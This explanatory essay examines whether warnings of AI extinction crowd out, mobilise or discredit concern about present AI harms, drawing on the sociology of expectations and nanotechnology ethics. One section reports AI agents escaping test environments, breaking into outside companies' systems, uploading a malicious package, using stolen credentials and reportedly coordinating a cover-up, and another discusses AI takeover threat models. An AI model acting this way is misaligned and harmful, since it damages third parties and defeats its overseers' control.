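# How Warnings of Long-Term AI Risk Affect Attention to Present AI Harms

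## The claim that long-term AI warnings distract from present harms

The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) reduces attention to AI's present harms. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Present harms are those that AI systems cause now or are about to cause, such as biased decisions about welfare or medical care, job loss, and injury to people who use AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some critics also count autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

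Opponents of the claim think that concern about one danger from AI makes people more concerned about others. Both sides accept that present harms deserve action, but they disagree about whether warnings of extinction make that action more or less likely.

The dispute first intensified in May 2023, when more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives and others, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (Brauner and Chan, 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). It began to intensify again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. According to Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

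### How critics put the claim

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' two reasons. They argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which encourages investment in technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of AI's risks and regulation. Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument step by step and found no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in investment.

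Others had raised this worry before the editorial. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from pressing current issues. One of them, an arts and humanities scholar, said such stories are easy to tell because a vivid thought experiment gives people something to talk about, whether or not the greatest risk lies there. In a May 2023 comment for the Oxford Internet Institute, Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) complained of "sci-fi" being "dressed up as science" and wrote that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people whom AI harms today. They gave the water and energy use of data centres as one example.

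Some critics also question the motives behind the warnings. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and a leading critic of the industry, described existential warnings as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Gebru repeated the charge in October 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), saying that technology leaders market their systems as "superintelligent" and lobby for "self-regulation" so that existing laws will not make them liable for faulty products. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, meaning that companies steer the rules that should bind them. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk gives them "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. Lennard also finds the timing suspicious,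 because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) is more charitable in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepting that Coxon spoke in good faith. Ball borrows the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's idea that existential claims may, intentionally or not, form a smokescreen in front of present dangers. The dangers Ball names are fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of copyright and deepfakes that subvert elections. Ball also thinks the warnings hide who is responsible, because executives talk about AI "agents" as if they were a natural phenomenon like a virus and leave out the companies that built and ran them.

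Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes the mildest version of this claim. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", Mollick told Axios in November 2026, but the focus on existential risk "is stealing all the attention". Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that Mollick thinks nobody will be able to talk about anything else if panic about AI settles on the idea that it will kill everyone. Mollick's main example is jobs, where governments could encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Mollick also fears that people will overlook the benefits of AI, such as a universal tutor.

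Branko Marcetic makes a different complaint in his Jacobin essay *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). He argues that exaggerated accounts of what AI can do have encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. If warnings of all-powerful AI are among those exaggerations, they help cause present harms as well as hide them.

### How opponents answer

Price and Connelly, who have both directed a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replied to *Nature* within weeks. They called it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two dangers at once. They also argued that the dangers are connected. If algorithms that addict people to their devices are worsening a mental health crisis, that crisis will make every other threat harder to handle. And people can notice some near-term threats, such as the use of language models to develop weapons of mass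 destruction, only by watching the newest systems closely.

They also argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Seven people died on the space shuttle Challenger after managers overruled engineers who had warned NASA about its seals, and a mistake about extinction would kill eight billion. This argument doesn't refute the claim that warnings distract from present harms, because warnings could do so and still be worth giving if the danger is large and likely enough. Much of the disagreement is about that likelihood, since a critic who thought extinction had a one in ten chance of happening would hardly call it a distraction.

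Brauner and Chan, who helped to draft the 2023 statement and gather its signatures, argued that present harms and extinction risk "share a common core". One shared cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as their designers intend. In their example, a health system meant to allocate care by need, but its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another shared cause is competition and weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority adopted AI risk profiles to be more efficient, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to push companies towards systems that humans cannot control. They therefore proposed measures meant to address both present harms and extinction risk, including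 independent audits, public oversight of computing power and a refusal to use lethal autonomous weapons.

They conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. They argued that one law could address both kinds of danger because the dangers share causes, but this does not show that legislators who are frightened of extinction will write such a law.

In 2026 the opposing claim gained new support on the political left, which is also the source of much of the criticism. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published on 14 September, the same day as Lennard's and Ball's essays, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in *Current Affairs*, joins the two concerns. Its summary line argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether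 or not it brings extinction, and that private companies should not have such power over the future.

### Three effects and three places

A warning about extinction from AI could affect concern about present harms in at least three ways. With crowding out, present harms receive less attention, worry, money or legislation because extinction receives more. With mobilisation, concern about extinction raises concern or action about present harms. With discrediting, the warning sounds implausible and so makes it easier to dismiss every concern about AI.

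Crowding out and discrediting both hurt people who campaign on present harms, but they would call for different remedies. Issuing fewer warnings would reduce crowding out. Discrediting depends on how believable the warnings sound, so supporting them with better evidence would help as much as not issuing them.

Each effect could occur in a person's worries, in public attention, or in how institutions spend money and make laws. The examples in the table are invented.

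| | Crowding out | Mobilisation | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's worries | A reader of extinction headlines worries less about losing a job to AI | The reader worries more about the job as well | The reader decides that all warnings about AI are exaggerated, including those about jobs |
| Public attention | Newspapers run fewer stories about AI companions | Reporters who came to cover extinction go on to cover AI companions | Commentators wave away a story about AI companions as one more scare |
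| Money and law of institutions | Governments move diplomats from talks on autonomous weapons to talks on rogue AI | Governments put more effort into both | Governments reject a weapons treaty as science fiction |

The best-known test of this claim measured concern among individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three survey experiments and found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce worry about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulation. That seems right, because public concern and institutional attention can change separately. Voters may remain as worried about their jobs as before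 while a parliamentary committee spends its only AI hearing of the year on rogue systems. A legislature may also pass a law on AI companions after a few terrible cases while most of the public is thinking about something else.

Most of the critics' arguments concern the lower two rows. Mollick talks about what people will be able to discuss, the *Nature* editors worried about who gets to shape regulation, and Lennard about what companies can avoid. These arguments could hold even if no citizen became less worried about bias or fraud. But a stalled bill on AI and jobs would not show that extinction warnings had stalled it, because bills fail for many reasons.

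The effects can also occur together. Warnings might mobilise some people and put others off, in which case a survey average would show little change. They might also make the public more worried about every danger of AI while new funding goes to only one.

### The labels "long-term" and "speculative"

Critics usually contrast present harms with dangers that they call long-term, hypothetical or speculative. This wording conflates when a danger might arrive, how good the evidence for it is, and how bad it would be. A danger can be near but uncertain, or distant but almost sure to come. Swoboda and colleagues found loose usage on both sides. Aidan Gomez, who criticised the focus on existential risk, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and Yoshua Bengio, who warns of such risks, did much the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential".

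The expected dates have also moved. In 2023 Brauner and Chan wrote of uncontrollable AI "within this decade or the next ones", and reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, expected systems to surpass human abilities broadly in five to 20 years. That May, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued that if the signatories believed existing systems "or their immediate successors" might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres.

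Some warnings of AI takeover, which may prove wrong, concern the next few years rather than the long term. By November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was giving such a warning in a series of lectures in Toronto. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military.

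Recent events have made it harder to call long-term AI risks "speculative". *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from December 2025, dismissed existential risk on the ground that "none of the prerequisite phenomena have materialised", naming AI that improves itself and AI that strategically works against human aims. Seven months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. According to Futrelle, independent investigators later found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on secret message boards.

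Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four similar incidents in which versions of its model Claude entered real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

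Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later also blamed the models for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task recklessly. It reported no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

Futrelle sees such events as a reason to take the fear seriously. Ball, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, replies that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, had left a route to the internet open and could have stopped the agents at any time. Both readings fit the facts. The break-ins make it hard to maintain that AI acts harmfully against its developers' wishes only in thought experiments, though they do not show that AI will seize control of anything. They are also present harms, since real companies suffered them.

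Even sceptics have accepted that the risk may not always remain hypothetical. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* proposes checkpoints on the way to extinction as warning signs to help people see when "the hypothetical risk becomes more pressing".

Concern about present harms also rests partly on forecasts. *Humanity in the Age of AI* lists the displacement of workers among the "observable harms". Some workers have lost work to AI, but Mollick speaks of mass job loss in the future tense ("There's going to be an effect of AI on jobs") and adds that not everything is happening immediately. A government that prepares for mass unemployment is acting on a prediction, as it would be if it prepared for an AI takeover, though governments have far more experience of workers losing jobs to machines.

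## How expectations about a technology shape what people do

Governments, companies and researchers often act on predictions about a technology years before anyone can check them. The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises and fears about a technology's future shape what people do now. Its early case studies are mostly about promises in fields such as medicine. They are relevant to the distraction claim because that claim also concerns how a prediction affects the people who hear it, whether or not it comes true.

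*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes its approach as looking at the future instead of into it. For example, a sociologist of expectations studies who says that surgeons will one day transplant pig kidneys into people, and what money, work or permission follows, rather than whether the transplants will happen. The central idea is that statements about the future have effects in the present. Sociologists call such statements performative because they can attract allies and money, lead governments to write rules, and oblige other people to take a position. One of Brown and Michael's examples is Al Gore's phrase "information superhighway", which gave the internet momentum by making one path of development seem necessary. They add that a prediction doesn't have to bring about the future it describes. Scientists and journalists have announced many medical breakthroughs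 that never led to a treatment.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that "promises are converted into requirements", citing the worldwide race to develop high-definition television as an example. A manufacturer might have doubted that viewers wanted sharper pictures, but it could not easily stay out once its rivals were investing.

In 1998 van Lente and Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of science and technology, published a study of the same process in membrane technology. Membranes are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back, for instance to take salt out of water. The process starts when advocates make a promise about what membranes in general will do. Companies, universities and ministries then have to decide whether to join in, and those that decline now risk being left behind. Those that join form an agenda,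 a list of problems to solve before membranes can do what the advocates promised. Researchers can ask for money to work on those problems, and accepting it obliges them to deliver. In this way "membrane technology", at first little more than a label, became a field with its own people and money.

Nobody in this sequence has to be fully convinced. A sceptical ministry may pay for membrane research because other countries do.

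An agenda also leaves things out. In the early 1990s many researchers expected that surgeons would soon transplant whole animal organs into people (xenotransplantation). Some researchers also hoped to treat brain disease with animal cells, but a government regulator told Brown and Michael that the field's official committee had a transplant surgeon and no neurologists or neurosurgeons, because "it's about whole organs". The same crowding out could happen in AI policy. If officials expect one danger above all, they will appoint people who understand it, and the people who know about other dangers will not be there to raise them.

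### Remembered promises and distance from research

Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and others involved in xenotransplantation, and held focus groups with members of the public. Hopes had once been so high that a leading British company foresaw clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, most of that hope had gone because researchers had overcome one form of tissue rejection but then encountered others. The interviewees largely agreed on this account.

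They disagreed about whether it would happen again with embryonic stem cells, which were then new. A kidney surgeon who admitted underestimating the problems of xenotransplantation still expected stem cells to advance quickly. The surgeon argued that putting a pig kidney into a human is "an unnatural thing to do", while stem cells work with biology. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", because scientists who need money are under pressure to exaggerate in every new field.

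Both used memories of earlier expectations to argue about a new one. Brown and Michael stress that such arguments are performative too. A researcher who says "we have heard this before" makes it harder for the new field to find allies, while one who says "this time is different" makes it easier. People argue about AI in the same way. Price and Connelly cited the ignored warnings before the Challenger disaster, and a critic might list failed predictions about AI to argue the other side. Neither kind of comparison can show whether a new warning is correct.

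Brown and Michael also found that certainty varied with distance from the research. They drew on the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie's 1990 study of missile guidance. Researchers who produce knowledge are uncertain about it because they have seen what can go wrong. People who use the knowledge without producing it are more confident, while outsiders, such as competitors or people with moral objections, are more uncertain again. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the research therefore has a trough where the users are. Scientists can move in and out of the trough, speaking cautiously in the laboratory and confidently to investors. As problems come to light over time, the trough narrows and fewer people remain certain. Brown and Michael call their evidence a "small fieldwork snapshot", so it illustrates this pattern more than it establishes it.

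Warnings about AI don't fit the trough neatly, because several of the most alarming come from people who build or study the most advanced systems. But much of what they report is uncertainty about how to control AI, as in Brauner and Chan's argument. If the pattern holds for AI, the most confident statements, whether of doom or safety, should come from people who rely on the research without doing it, such as investors, officials and commentators.

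### Hype and disappointment

Brown (2003) argues in *Hope Against Hype* that exaggeration is almost unavoidable because promises compete with one another, and a modest one doesn't attract enough interest to win allies and investment. Drawing on van Lente, Brown describes how advocates strengthen a promise as doubts grow, until they can no longer sustain it and expectations fall suddenly. Supporters then look for someone to blame and move to a newer field. Expectations for xenotransplantation in Britain collapsed in this way. The drug company Novartis withdrew its money from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

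Many people know this pattern from the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which a technology passes through inflated expectations, disillusionment and then stability. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine note that consultants offer such models to guide investment, whereas academic researchers study the effects of the expectations themselves. Critics of Gartner's model call it inaccurate and too simple. Brown and Michael point out that the wider story of optimism followed by disappointment is circular, because people take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young and then use its youth to explain the high expectations.

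A promise about a technology can spur innovation even if it later fails. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells set off a race to innovate among organisations that might otherwise have waited for one another. Early scholars of expectations were also interested in this productive side, for example in the editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises their point as a loop in which a promise brings investment, talent and legitimacy, and these make it more likely to come true.

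When a promise fails, the people who made it often don't suffer the consequences. Brown describes how many Icelanders bought shares in deCODE, a company that planned to use the nation's genetic records, after their government supported the company. The shares later fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

Promises can also make people accept harm in the present. Regulators usually weigh the harm of research against its expected benefits, so exaggerated benefits can justify more harm. Brown gives the example of severe experiments on monkeys, which the authorities allowed partly because animal organs seemed to be "just around the corner". Governments could likewise accept harm from AI because they expect it to cure diseases or fear that a rival country will build it first.

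Brown also describes an early version of the distraction claim, aimed at a hope instead of a fear. In 2003 the British government published a plan for genetics that promised £10 million over three years to revive gene therapy research. Critics said the plan was too optimistic and drew attention away from basic health services. Brown reports this criticism but doesn't show that any service lost money. Brown also quotes a warning that after too much hype about genes, "the public will soon stop listening", and genetics will lack the trust it needs for its legitimate goals. Some patients with Parkinson's disease had already become sceptical. They told Brown and Michael that they heard about each new breakthrough and then never heard of it again.

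### When the expectation is a fear

The theory extends to fears because promises and fears often rest on the same belief about a technology's power. Brown writes that risk and opportunity inflate "one another in equal measure". For example, if biotechnology can remake life, it can also go terribly wrong. A fear can therefore gain force as a promise does, when someone voices it, others have to respond, an agenda forms, and people find funding and jobs to work on it. Hope may still have an advantage in public argument. Brown and Michael cite a study of parliamentary debates on embryo research in which hopeful visions of the future seemed especially hard to attack.

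A warning about a technology may also work as advertising if it shares the sales pitch's assumption that the technology is powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this kind of alarm "criti-hype". *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, Vice's introduction to a podcast with Vinsel, describes claims that a technology could ruin us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had earlier made a related complaint, that people writing on the ethics of nanotechnology worried about its consequences without first asking whether its promises were plausible.

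A warning that a product might end the world could help the company that makes it. An investor may conclude that the product is powerful enough to be very profitable, a general may decide that no rival should get it first, and a legislator may decide that only the people who built it understand it well enough to write the rules. The warning could have these effects even if the person giving it wasn't trying to sell anything. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that people who take part in hype help create it, because exaggerated news articles and social media posts produce the attention and urgency that make up hype. By that reasoning, a journalist who repeats an exaggerated warning in good faith also adds to the hype.

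Several recent studies apply this sociology to AI companies. Barkett closely reads two essays from late 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett finds that both men admit to risks but fit them into an optimistic story in which transformative AI is bound to arrive and companies like theirs are needed to make it go well. Admitting danger can then make them look like responsible guides. But Barkett examines only two essays and says that close reading can't show whether readers were persuaded. Both men have since called for a slowdown, which is hard to fit into the same optimistic story, although Lennard suspects that call is convenient too.

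*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues more broadly that hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, lasts longer than ordinary hype. Ordinary hype fades because people soon see whether a product works. "Deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check it now. Its promoters describe AGI as close enough to need investment now, but leave it distant enough that nobody can hold them to account. Belsunces Gonçalves applies this to fears as well as hopes. When defence analysts compare AGI to nuclear weapons, for example, they help to justify huge investments and make its developers look like strategic assets. The paper is less reliable on the order of events. It places a March 2023 public letter calling for a pause in AI development six days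 after a Senate hearing held that May.

This analysis applies better to vague warnings than to dated ones. Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years will look wrong if none happens by then. A date gives people a reason to act soon, but it also exposes the speaker, and perhaps everyone else who warns about AI, to the disappointment that Brown describes.

The evidence that warnings advertise AI is weaker than the argument for it. These studies show that companies' language about danger would suit a sales pitch, but not that anyone bought, invested or deregulated because of it. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on investment.

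A reply also follows from van Lente's own theory. If people can turn a promise into a requirement, they can do the same with a warning. A company that says its product might kill everyone gives its opponents a reason to demand that it stop, and makes it harder for the company to call their demands hysterical. Critics have already done this, for instance by telling the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement to shut down their data centres if they believed it.

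Such demands constrain a company only if someone can enforce them. A television manufacturer that ignored high definition risked losing customers, but an AI company that issues a warning and carries on as before may lose nothing unless legislators, courts, investors or its own staff hold it to its words. Sincerity matters less than it might seem, since an insincere warning could still frighten a parliament into passing a law, and a sincere one could still attract investors.

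### What the theory predicts for present harms

The sociology of expectations explains how a fear becomes influential, but it does not by itself explain whether other concerns gain or lose attention as a result. Some research on AI suggests they gain it, and some suggests they lose it.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that people who treat the arrival of superhuman AI as inevitable shift governance towards speculative long-term risks and away from action in the present. This crowding out is plausible, because officials who think one future is certain will plan for it. The paper also finds fatalism among some critics of AI's existing harms, who describe those harms as so deeply rooted that governing them seems futile. So a discouraging story about present harms could also reduce action on them.

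Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, analysed all eight reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) published between 2021 and 2024 as part of its exercises in anticipating health technologies. Tucker sorted their statements about AI into "strong" narratives, which present AI as humanlike, superintelligent or hugely transformative and include talk of existential risk, and "weak" narratives, which concern particular uses in particular settings. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they justified the urgency of the exercise. The main text dealt with matters such as biased systems, poor data and unequal access.

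The WHO case is a counterexample to the idea that dramatic talk always pushes practical problems off an agenda. It is weak evidence for mobilisation, though, because the WHO might have written just as much about bias without the dramatic introductions. The WHO is also a health agency whose staff had reasons to prefer practical topics, and Tucker thinks it used the exercises to support policies it already had. A body with a vaguer mandate might be easier to divert from practical problems.

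Critics of technology may also be distracted from present harms. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the technologies that are hurting people now. If Vinsel is right, novelty in general draws some attention away from present harms, and would do so even if nobody mentioned extinction.

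The membrane study suggests that it also matters how broadly people define a label. Researchers with different interests could share in the money for "membrane technology" because the term covered all of them. Similarly, a fund or committee for "AI safety" might cover AI companions and biased decisions as well as rogue systems, so alarm about extinction could bring funding to work on present harms. If its founders define safety as the prevention of extinction, the fund or committee would exclude that work. The terms of a grant or the membership list of a committee can show which definition applies.

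Each effect would leave different evidence, and each has a rival explanation that researchers would need to rule out.

| Effect | Evidence for it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | After a surge of extinction warnings, a parliament moves staff and hearings from AI companions to rogue AI, and its members give the warnings as their reason | Interest in AI companions was already falling |
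| Mobilisation | Legislators who first took up AI because of extinction go on to sponsor a bill on job loss | A wave of layoffs would have led them to sponsor it anyway |
| Discrediting | Trust in warnings about autonomous weapons falls most among people who have heard extinction warnings and found them absurd | These people already distrusted all criticism of AI |
| No effect | Attention to each harm follows its own events, such as a lawsuit or a layoff, whatever happens to extinction warnings | Mobilisation and discrediting cancel each other out |

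Timing alone would rarely show whether warnings of long-term risk affected attention to present harms. If hearings on AI companions increased in the same month as extinction warnings, a teenager's death might explain the hearings, and a resignation at an AI company might explain the warnings. Statements by the people who called the hearings would help, as would a comparison with a similar country or committee that the warnings hardly reached.

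Expectations can also increase concern about a present harm. In 2023 OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania published a working paper on how language models could affect work. Belsunces Gonçalves says the paper added to the alarm about jobs. A forecast of mass unemployment can attract allies, money and legislation, just as a forecast of extinction can.

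## Whether attention and worry are limited

Warnings of extinction can crowd out present harms only if people can worry about a limited number of dangers, or if newspapers and parliaments must drop one danger to take up another. Philosophers were arguing about this premise well before the current dispute over AI, and psychologists have since tested part of it.

### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

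In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized work on the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some scholars were debating whether people would have a right to live forever, or how to protect privacy once machines could read minds. Nordmann thought they started with an "if" about a merely possible development, moved to a "then" about a consequence that demanded attention now, and ended up treating the development as certain.

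One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If doctors could ever stop it, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. This conditional then becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however remote success may be. Extrapolation can also hide the "if". Paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006. The draft minutes of one workshop projected from this that such patients might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020.

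Nordmann also called ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on "incredible futures". While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, doctors were already treating tremors and severe depression with electrodes that could alter a patient's mood.

Nordmann asserted that attention and worry are limited but didn't measure this. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones offer writing on stem cells as evidence. Ethicists who wrote about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of embryos and largely neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the trade in human tissue. Researchers were already destroying embryos, so the case suggests that two present concerns can compete as easily as a present and a future one. It doesn't show that the neglected topics would have received more attention if ethicists had written less about embryos.

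The total amount of ethical concern can also grow. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, found that six years after a well-known call for work on the ethics of nanotechnology, the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Excitement about nanotechnology had thus increased the total amount of ethical work. Nordmann and Rip complained that most of this work was too futuristic, and that few ethicists were studying nearer developments such as the remote monitoring of patients. Their objection was about opportunity cost, since the same people could have studied those nearer developments instead.

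### Unlikely dangers and grave ones

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, some speculative possibilities would do great harm or great good, and people ought to work out which ones so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the benefits. This takes ethical analysis, so speculative possibilities deserve ethical consideration. Without it, science would develop with no moral guidance, and ethicists could only react to problems that had already arrived.

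King and colleagues accept that some unlikely futures matter but object that the argument doesn't show which ones. Nobody has time to examine every imaginable future, so they would choose the most morally important and most likely ones. Roache rejected likelihood as a filter and gave two examples. One was a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. The other was a child trapped in a cave, whom rescuers would try to save even if they would probably fail.

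The lawsuit is a poor example because, as King and colleagues point out, it shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously. They add that a rule against any activity with some chance of causing a catastrophe would ban all chemical synthesis, since a new compound might conceivably destroy the ozone layer. The cave example is harder to dismiss, but the child is certainly in danger and only the rescue is doubtful, whereas people disagree about whether AI will endanger humanity.

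*Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) makes a more careful case for attending to grave but unlikely risks. The title is Price's proposed slogan for this principle, which he and Connelly had already used to argue against *Nature*. His argument depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An emergency room treats many people who aren't having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be the worst mistake of all, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

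Price suggests that an acceptable risk of extinction from AI would be very low. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per shuttle launch, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats even that rate as a very crude upper limit for AI.

This principle invites an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any activity by imagining a terrible enough result. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are "very far from tiny" and that leading scientists in the field are among those worried.

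The principle explains when to stop ignoring a danger, but not how many people should then work on it. Price admits that time and money are finite and recommends that one community deal with short-term and long-term risks together. That might reduce waste, but the community would still have to divide its time.

### When the danger is no longer remote

Nordmann used AI as one of his examples. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that anyone who pictured the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously, and called the prospect "incredible".

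That judgement looks much weaker in 2026, partly by Nordmann's own standards. He contrasted speculation about nanotechnology with concern about global warming, where people first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He also accepted "reasonable extrapolations", which readers could recognise, for example, by their use as a basis for research that is already funded. Companies now openly fund attempts to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the break-ins of 2026 gave investigators real failures of control to study. Concern about losing control of AI therefore meets much of Nordmann's standard. Extinction would take several further steps, and a writer could still slide from "if" to "then" at each one.

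The claim that attention is scarce doesn't depend on how remote a risk is. A journalist who spends a week on AI takeover cannot spend the same week on AI companions, whether the chance of takeover is one in a million or one in ten. The probability does affect whether the journalist has made a mistake. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson writes that unrealistic scenarios can do harm if they divert attention from more urgent issues. If takeover is both realistic and urgent, present harms may still lose attention, but people would then have to argue about whether that is the right choice of priorities.

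Nordmann's recommendation that ethicists examine current research and the promises made for it also still applies. For AI, that would mean studying how companies train, test and sell their current systems, which is useful to people worried about either present harms or long-term risks.

### The distraction argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' case about AI as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, listed in the table. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. They ask three questions about each effect.

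| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since the money could also support work on present harms |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and call for self-regulation | Partly; academics, politicians and civil society groups also take part | Probably not; tobacco and energy executives had similar influence, and usually played risks down | It could |
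| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence; Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" | Probably not; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting risks | It could, if companies played down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Little evidence; California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems | Evidence against; the same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

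Swoboda and colleagues also find the second premise weak, because attention and resources are "not always zero-sum". They argue that existential risk is so broad that discussing it may lead people to consider many other dangers. They cite a 2023 analysis which found that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving funds. They concede "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

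Their criticism is most convincing on causation. Critics often assume that one thing caused another because the two happened together, as with warnings and rising investment. But the reconstruction requires critics to show all four effects, when any one of them could be enough. Mollick's complaint is simply that attention is limited, which doesn't depend on any of the four.

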